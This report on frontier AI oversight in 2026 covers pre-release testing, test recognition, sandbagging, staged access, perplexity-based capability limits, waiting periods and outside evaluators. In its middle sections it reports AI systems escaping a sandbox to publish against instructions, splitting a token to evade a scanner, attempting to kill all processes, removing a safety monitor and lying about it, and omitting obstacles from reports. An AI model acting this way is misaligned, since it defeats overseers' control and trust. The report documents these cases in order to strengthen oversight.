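Jain didn't say what score would meet the bar. GPT-6.2 Astra reached customers seven weeks later. It performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, a fault at least related to the one that stopped GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have had good reasons to treat GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra differently, but without a published pass mark, outsiders can't check whether it applied the bar consistently.

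### Failures that appeared only in internal use

The long-running OpenAI model mentioned in the first section is the clearest example of a model with a problem that pre-release tests missed. Only a limited group of staff could use it. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

In one task, the model took part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had instructed it to post the results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's instructions, spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, and published its method. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox stopped them.

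OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen it, so a supervised trial inside one company affected work elsewhere. OpenAI lists six later record entries that cite the submission, including one from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest.

In another case, a scanner detected an authentication token, a kind of password for software, and blocked the model. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and put it back together while the program ran. It wrote that it was doing this to get around the scanner. A system that checks one action at a time can miss this kind of plan, because each step may look acceptable on its own.

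Before restoring access, OpenAI trained the model to retain instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that tracks the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session so the user can review it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity.

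At least one of those judgements is debatable. The model tried to run a command that would have killed every process it had permission to stop on that machine, and the command did no harm only because it timed out. An evaluator concerned with the model's choices might rate the attempt as more serious than one concerned with the damage would.

The case also supports OpenAI's approach in one respect. Because few people had access and the company was monitoring them, it found the problems before any customer used the model. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so each test has to be followed by limited use, close monitoring and a way to withdraw access.

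Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder failures. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got round restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, but it withheld the organisations' names and many details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

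### Can a model recognise a test?

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will make it look safer than it is. Suppose an older model misbehaves in 8 per cent of real tasks and recognises half of all tests. A newer one misbehaves in 10 per cent of real tasks but recognises 80 per cent of tests. If both behave perfectly whenever they recognise one, then

measured rate = real rate × share of tests not recognised

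| | Real rate | Tests not recognised | Measured rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older model | 8% | 50% | 4% |
| Newer model | 10% | 20% | 2% |

The newer model looks twice as safe, although it is worse. These numbers are invented, but developers report that recognition is increasing. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra. thezvi reports much more of it in Gemini 4 Argon than in earlier Gemini models, with mixed evidence on how much it affects the results. Anthropic's Risk Report lists as one of its limitations that recognition may be more common than the company believes.

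A model that recognizes a test of ability could also do badly on purpose to avoid stricter controls, which is called sandbagging. thezvi suspects this in GPT-6.2 Astra's biology results, partly because of its answers to SecureBio. A simpler explanation is that the model is weak at the work, and two outside experts found it weak at thinking up threats. Poor answers alone can't show which explanation is right.

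Developers can look for sandbagging in the model's written reasoning. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, describes how Anthropic had a model examine 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from Opus 4.6's dangerous-capability evaluations, including some from partly trained versions. If a model sandbagged openly in 0.3 per cent of transcripts, a sample of that size would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one example (1 − 0.997^1000).

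The calculation applies only to sandbagging that the examining model can recognise. Anthropic thinks a model would be unlikely to sandbag often without ever mentioning it in its reasoning. thezvi doubts this will last, and later results give him some support, since GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on simulated Codex work, which makes it harder for the model to recognise a test because the tasks closely resemble its normal work. This only partly solves the problem. Monitoring during internal deployment also helps because the work is real, but the company gets this evidence only after the model has access to internal systems.

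### Missed abilities, short deadlines and self-judgement

Tests can also underestimate an honest model if the testers don't know how to draw out its full abilities. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that, in its tests, GPT-5.6 Sol could not carry out a complete cyberattack on its own. In July, copies of Sol without their usual guardrails, working with a more capable unreleased model, broke into Hugging Face. The unreleased model may have done the hardest parts, so the break-in doesn't disprove the June finding, but it shows that testers learn little about what several models can do together from testing one.

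OpenAI treats each measurement of ability as a minimum and adds a safety margin. To avoid mistaking a refusal for a lack of ability, testers can also use helpful-only variants, which are versions of a model trained not to refuse. Of the twelve company policies that METR compared in December 2025, nine had conditions for halting a deployment, but only seven committed to drawing out a model's full abilities.

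Thorough testing also takes longer than companies often allow. According to testers cited by TechBriefly (2025), OpenAI gave them six months to test GPT-4 but less than a week to test o3, a reasoning model released in 2025. They found some of GPT-4's concerning abilities only after two months. Under a voluntary US scheme created in June 2026, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before it goes to trusted partners. That is much longer than the reported testing time for o3, but half the time it took to find those abilities in GPT-4.

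Faster automated tests may make up for some of the lost time, and testers who have worked on several of a company's models can draw on that experience. Both help less with unfamiliar behaviour, such as that of the long-running model, which OpenAI noticed only because people were using the model.

The problem of OpenAI judging its own model is harder to fix. The company pays for the model, chooses most of the tests, interprets the results and decides on the release. Outside assessors can publish more detailed work, but only after OpenAI has reviewed it for confidentiality and accuracy. California, which sued the company in November, alleges that OpenAI's culture puts growth and speed ahead of safety. The attorney general counts 80 incidents that he says showed a loss of control, according to ITPro.

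Some of the assessors who began work at OpenAI in November are evaluating the company's checks. Transluce, an independent evaluator, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. According to the plan quoted by thezvi, Apollo Research will assess whether strong tests and red-teaming cause models to work against their developers, whether models have tried to do so during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal such attempts.

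Governments have more power over a release than a hired assessor does. CNA's *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* reports that in June 2026, OpenAI limited the model's first release to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request. OpenAI accepted this as a temporary step but said such oversight should not become a permanent standard, because it would keep useful tools from developers, businesses and security professionals.

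### Staged access since GPT-2

Widening access in steps is the oldest way to supervise the release of language models. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, because it worried about automated fake text. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters over the following months, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

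Miles Brundage, who later led policy research at OpenAI, defends this caution in Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety*. He says the company shared what it had learned at each stage, and that the approach fit its later policy of releasing models gradually and learning from their use. Nobody could have been sure in advance that GPT-2 would turn out to be harmless, as it did.

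OpenAI had already trained all four versions before the first release, so the stages controlled only access. A stage could not be undone, because anyone could keep a copy of the published parameters. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw access after a bad result, which makes each step less risky.

Companies now vary access by user and task. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos only to cybersecurity firms, so they could repair widely used software before attackers had similar tools. thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, calls it the first model since GPT-2 that a developer initially withheld from the public altogether. By September, Anthropic was releasing one model to everyone as Fable 5.1, with strict safeguards, and to vetted users as Mythos 5.1, with looser ones.

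Google first released Gemini 4 Argon to trusted security teams. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, Google plans to give access next to paying developers and subscribers to its most expensive plan, then release the model more widely. During this rollout, Google is collecting feedback from early testers and adjusting the model's guardrails.

How much a model helps with hacking can depend heavily on the user's access level. OpenAI tested its models on high-risk hacking requests, such as getting past a login or gaining extra control over a system. The standard GPT-5.6, with its guardrails on, completed 1.5 per cent of them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which has extra security training and refuses less often, is available only to professionals in the higher tier of OpenAI's vetted programme. It completed 95 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’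 requests far less often* (2026).

With a gap that wide, much of the protection depends on vetting the right people and keeping their accounts secure. The company's own staff may also have the least restricted version. Google said it would release Argon without cyber guardrails to trusted defenders and its internal teams, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*. The first users can therefore have the most dangerous version of a model when the company has the least experience of how it behaves.

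## Could capability be raised in agreed steps, and who would verify them?

In the last nine days of November 2026, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic proposed that developers raise capability in agreed steps, taking each step only after showing that their safeguards are ready for it. They gave no value for the first limit. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) notes that OpenAI's first post names no other developer that has agreed. Anthropic has begun to hold back some of its work, and both companies have given outside evaluators access.

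### What the companies promised and what they only proposed

In his essay of 22 November, Pachocki asked developers to compare their models by pretraining loss and to use that measure in shared safety standards. He wants them to stay within common limits until their ability to understand and monitor models reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, developers would also agree on common tests and on ways to check one another's safety claims. Pachocki expects that AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, as Mint's *Explained* reports, and that capabilities might then grow faster than monitoring improves.

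Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea on 30 November. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarises their two principles. Limits on how far AI may exceed people can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer should pass each threshold only after showing that it has enough safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

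On the same day, Anthropic's Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model from November to January. No incident prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by then. The company has also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It keeps any model that advances the frontier out of research on future models, except for safety work, for 14 days after training, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

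Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with more than 100 to follow, and that Anthropic has found and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei presents all these measures as experiments and does not commit to them permanently.

The pretraining delay only partly qualifies as a gate. Anthropic has the authority to stop the run and has used it, but the run's start depends on whether the company is satisfied with its own work, and outsiders can't measure that satisfaction.

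Amodei also wants laws that would bind every frontier developer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles, which Diario TI describes in more detail:

1. Developers would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as at release.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block a release, an internal use or a training run.
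3. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company, much as supervisors do in banks.
4. A much more capable model could not help advance the next frontier models for 60 to 90 days, except through safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. Regulators would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

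The second and fifth principles would put a gate on training itself, which the laws in California and New York do not.

| Measure | Status at the end of November | Who decides what happens next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Under way until January or later | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | In force as an experiment | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's hold on general releases | In force | Anthropic |
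| OpenAI's publication of its loss figures | Done | OpenAI, for future figures |
| Common limits for all developers | Proposed by OpenAI | Nobody named |
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Proposed by Amodei | Congress, then an agency |
| Legal capability thresholds | Proposed by Amodei, without values | Congress, then an agency |

### Why perplexity attracts as a yardstick

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss. Suppose a model gives the three tokens that actually appear in a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which average 1.39, and e^1.39 is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among four tokens.

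OpenAI's published figures are logarithms of perplexity, although news reports often call them perplexity scores. If the logarithms are natural, GPT-3.5's 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.7, and the 0.76 at which a model began to resolve open mathematics problems corresponds to 2.1. The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68, which would be a perplexity of about 2.0.

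A shared limit needs a measure that stays useful as models improve. Pachocki points out that by the time of GPT-4, models had largely saturated the tests used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, whereas OpenAI has tracked loss throughout. Developers can also measure loss at every checkpoint, before they give the model any tools.

Loss also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on computing power would miss. For this reason, Tenobrus of METR, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, considers perplexity much better than compute alone, though he doubts it is exactly the right measure. The measure would also work the same way whether people or AI systems had designed the training method.

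### Where the yardstick fails

Microsoft's AI chief objects that different companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, with a total loss of 200. One tokenizer splits the text into 250 tokens, for an average loss of 0.80 per token, and the other into 200, for an average of 1.00. The difference of 0.20 is more than three times the drop from 0.76 to 0.70. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would give both models the same score.

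Differences in the test text are harder to fix. OpenAI measures loss on its own internal code, which it can't publish without letting others train on it. A model trained mostly on code might score better on that text than an equally able model trained on a broader mix. An outside body could keep a secret collection of varied texts and test every developer's checkpoints on it. Even then, a developer near a limit would have a reason to make its model predict that kind of text badly, because a worse score would let it keep training.

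Loss also doesn't reflect advances made after pretraining, as Pachocki acknowledges. A limit on the base model's loss would have applied equally to DeepSeek's R1-Zero before and after the RL run that greatly raised its mathematics score.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit. He compared openly released reasoning models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. With base-model perplexity held fixed, the index rose 52 per cent as fast as it did for the best open models overall (95 per cent confidence interval: 35 to 75 per cent). The result was about the same whether he measured perplexity on code, web text or other pretraining data.

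If frontier models normally gained 10 points a year, a cap on perplexity would therefore cut that to about 5.2, and two years of progress would take nearly four. Ivanov treats this as the most such a cap could slow progress, and he isn't sure the trend holds for the leading closed models. Under a cap, developers would probably spend more on RL and longer reasoning, which could speed up the remaining progress.

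Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach on the test text, so equal reductions in loss may not be equal steps in ability. A reduction from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 23 per cent of the avoidable loss if the minimum were 0.50, but 38 per cent if it were 0.60. Pachocki expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the minimum. If he is right, steps of a fixed size would become riskier over time, so an agreement would have to make them smaller.

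PYMNTS also reports that, according to Google DeepMind researchers, a low score does not prove that a model is accurate. A model that has learned to predict a common error gets a low score on texts that repeat it. This matters less for limiting a model's general ability than for judging its reliability.

Pachocki would address most of these problems by basing the limits on other measurements as well. He also thinks that developers who agree to be transparent can find ways to compare base models. Both replies are reasonable, but the limits would have to rely heavily on the other measurements, because RL and long reasoning now account for much of what makes models useful and dangerous.

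### Can developers measure an ability before it is dangerous?

An agreed step is useful only if developers can tell they are near it before they cross it. Loss falls gradually and engineers see it all the time, so they can tell when it is nearing an agreed value. But Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which values. A developer can see that a model's loss is approaching 0.70 without knowing whether the model will be able to break into a power company's network at that point.

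That uncertainty is a reason to pause. Developers could agree to stop at 0.70, test the model thoroughly, and use the results to choose the next limit. To justify stopping, they would only need to know that going beyond 0.70 might be dangerous. OpenAI's forecast for the range below 0.70 is at least specific enough for others to check later, although "transformative" could describe either a new proof or a new way to attack software.

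The tests at each stop would have to measure dangerous skills directly. A base model can fail tasks that it will be able to do after RL, so testers would need to put a copy through substantial post-training before judging it. That copy could be dangerous, and the developer would then be relying on containment for a model that the limit was meant to keep it from using.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given country may build AI above a specified level of capability. This definition doesn't depend on loss, so it would cover gains from RL. However, regulators would need a test that detects the specified level in time, and by early 2026 Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out that its models had reached its next threshold for autonomous research. Timely detection is most plausible for skills that develop gradually, such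 as writing working attacks on known software flaws, and least plausible for behaviour that nobody has thought to test.

### Would safeguards that work at one level work at the next?

OpenAI wants developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they cross each capability threshold. At that point, they can test the safeguards only on weaker models. If monitoring catches 99 per cent of bad actions by today's model, the developer has to argue that it will still catch nearly all bad actions by a more capable model that tries to evade monitoring.

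OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra gives reason for doubt. In the tests described earlier, the model never attacked the surrounding security systems. But in October, OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on Astra had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA. The tests hadn't shown that the model would never interfere with oversight, even at the capability level OpenAI had already reached.

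Smaller steps make a safety case easier to argue, because the next model differs less from the one already tested. A developer could also predict how well its safeguards would work on the next model, then compare the prediction with the result. Several correct predictions would give outsiders more reason to trust the next one, whereas a safety case that describes only the present model gives them no track record to judge.

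Under Amodei's waiting period, the developer trains the new model first, then studies it before letting it help build its successor. The developer can test safeguards on the actual model, and so has less to extrapolate. But the model already exists by then, and someone could steal it or it could escape.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doesn't see why Amodei believes Anthropic can build such AI safely, or would notice in time if it couldn't. Mowshowitz supports independent audits of risk assessments but worries that a company could satisfy the wording without taking the exercise seriously, and cites Anthropic's separate compliance framework as an example. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. The promise would be easier to assess if Amodei said what evidence would change his mind.

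### How much would a waiting period slow development?

The wait is meant to slow what researchers call recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Amodei distinguishes AI that helps human researchers from AI that improves itself with no human involvement, which he calls dangerous and ill-advised for any company. He thinks no model can do this today, but that one may be able to soon. According to WPXI, METR believes AI assistance already explains much of Anthropic's recent increase in speed.

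Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose a new model would make research s times as fast as it was with the old one. During a wait of w days, researchers continue at the old speed, so the successor arrives later by

extra days = w × (1 − 1/s)

provided the remaining research would take longer than the wait at the old speed.

| Speed-up from the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
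| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 3 times | 9 days | 40 days | 60 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

Developers lose little by waiting while models are modest assistants, and more as models take over the work. The wait also limits how often the loop can repeat. If each new model had to wait before helping with the next, a 90-day wait would allow about four rounds of self-improvement a year, and Anthropic's 14-day wait up to 26. Anthropic's version gives staff time to examine a model, but would hardly slow rapid self-improvement.

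A law would also have to define a "much more capable" model. A developer could release many small improvements, none large enough to trigger the wait, and use each one to help develop the next. The exemption for safety work creates another difficulty, because research on making a model follow instructions can make it both safer and more capable.

### Would rivals keep to the same steps?

OpenAI argues that developers need shared rules because a cautious company would otherwise fall behind, and says its September halt came "at a real competitive cost". Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay very substantial, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. Anthropic's shares still rose 15.9 per cent on the day the delay was announced, though one day's trading can have many causes.

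Google has shown no sign of slowing down. By Freedom Bunker's count, it released four frontier models in the Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a paper from GovAI, proposes a way for rival developers to pause together. Whenever a model fails a set of dangerous-capability evaluations, its developer pauses some of its research and notifies the other developers, who pause related work. They analyse the dangerous capability, put precautions in place, and resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds. The plan doesn't require developers to predict where the danger begins, because a failed evaluation triggers the pause. But the developer that finds the problem has to report it and lose time, and its rivals have to accept a pause based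 on someone else's results.

Amodei thinks companies can also influence one another without an agreement. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", responsible practices attract staff and customers, and other companies copy them. He says he has seen this happen with recruits. At his suggestion, they tell the companies they turn down why they chose Anthropic. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic also encourages others to race towards more powerful AI by competing for the lead to set an example. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field. He also says self-regulation isn't enough, because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public. He wants compliance to be mandatory, as in aviation and medicine.

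A US law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, who Amodei says are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. If each 90-day wait delayed a US model by 60 days while Chinese progress continued at the same speed, a six-month lead would disappear after about three model generations. In response, Amodei proposes combining domestic limits with controls on chip exports and on China's remote use of data centres. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has room for reasonable precautions, and thinks its lead is larger than Amodei does. The AI Futures Project, whose earlier plan put international coordination first, now says starting with domestic rules may be good.

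Openly released models are another gap in any agreement. Anyone who has downloaded a model's parameters can continue post-training it, and no regulator can enforce a waiting period on everyone who has a copy. Ivanov's results suggest that this further training could improve the models considerably, since open models improved a lot over time even when their base models were equally good. Under Amodei's proposals, a regulator could block a dangerous model before its developer published the parameters, but could not recall copies afterwards.

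### Who should set the limits?

Neither of OpenAI's proposals names a first limit, and Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman also don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei answers part of this objection by proposing an agency with the power to set thresholds and block models, but he doesn't suggest any values either. Leaving the values to an agency is defensible, since the right threshold depends on safeguards that are still changing. Until the agency sets them, though, nobody can say whether the law would have stopped any existing model.

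Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects to giving officials this power. Freedom Bunker quotes his complaint that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the people who could shut it down. Le Pogam also expects large companies with many lawyers to help write the rules and use them to keep competitors out.

Amodei answers the second charge by exempting smaller companies. Anthropic's June 2026 framework, described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Most start-ups would fall well below these limits. But a company that grew large enough to compete would still face rules its rivals had helped shape, so the exemption only partly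 answers Le Pogam's argument. Independent appeals and published reasons for each decision would better address his worry about officials.

Others think the proposals are too weak. Congressman Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, wants a ban on AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei considers even a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build such AI first and because he expects great benefits from it. Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included every relevant country. His main disagreement with Casar is about enforcement if he would, and about whether people can build such systems safely at all if he wouldn't.

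### How outsiders could check a training run

Verifying limits on training requires different evidence from verifying limits on release. An evaluator who tests only the finished model can't tell whether an earlier version crossed a threshold or whether later training taught the model to hide a problem.

The simplest way to assess a training run is to test its checkpoints. An outside group can send the developer fixed tests to run, or test the checkpoints itself and follow up anything suspicious. Halfway through RL, for example, a model might begin to write openly about deceiving its graders, then later stop mentioning it. Comparing checkpoints could reveal this change, but would miss the behaviour if the model never showed it openly.

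When a checkpoint behaves badly in an outside test, for example by deceiving its users, assessors need to see the training material to find the cause. This includes the example answers, the environments in which the model practised, the rewards, and a sample of the model's attempts. These records may show that one faulty grader rewarded deception, which the developer can repair, or that hundreds of environments rewarded it slightly, which is much harder to correct.

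Assessors can also examine the decisions staff made during the run. If engineers repeatedly saw alarming reasoning and each time added examples of more reassuring reasoning, the final model might have learned only to sound reassuring, even though each correction could look sensible on its own. A log of what staff saw and how they responded would show how often they had made such corrections.

Developers have good reason to protect this material from competitors. They can keep training data on their own machines and limit how much an assessor takes away. An important algorithm is harder to protect because an assessor can remember it, so developers have to rely on confidentiality agreements. Developers and assessors could start with an old run, or with the data used between two checkpoints that behave very differently. Assessors can do much of this work while training continues, so it needn't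 delay a release as much as tests of a finished model.

The evidence they need depends on the rule they are checking:

| Rule | What an outsider would need | How a developer might evade it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit on perplexity | Scores for checkpoints on secret texts, and records of all large runs | Hide a run, or train the model to do badly on similar texts |
| Waiting period | Records of which models worked on which research | Label capability research as safety work |
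| Proof of safeguards | The safety case, and permission to attack the safeguards | Choose easy tests, or tests the model recognises |
| Delay to pretraining | Records of how the company used its computers | Start the run under another name |

A single missing run could undermine most of these checks, so evaluators need to see all of the company's computing. This is one argument for placing them inside the company instead of sending them one model at a time.

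### What outside evaluators have begun to do

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give embedded evaluators access like an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei says evaluators have since begun work at Anthropic. OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors go further than the tests of finished models described in the previous section, because they include work on models during training.

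At Anthropic's invitation, METR's researchers studied internal data and interviewed staff to estimate how much the company's development has sped up. A speed limit would need this kind of measurement, and outsiders could not have made it from released models alone.

Mowshowitz values the evaluators' work but says that neither company is providing the full employee-like access it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect. The White House Accord, signed in September, encourages similar arrangements across the industry but is voluntary. Evaluators currently work by invitation, so a company that expects an embarrassing finding can limit their access or not invite them. Amodei's proposed law would prevent companies from doing either.
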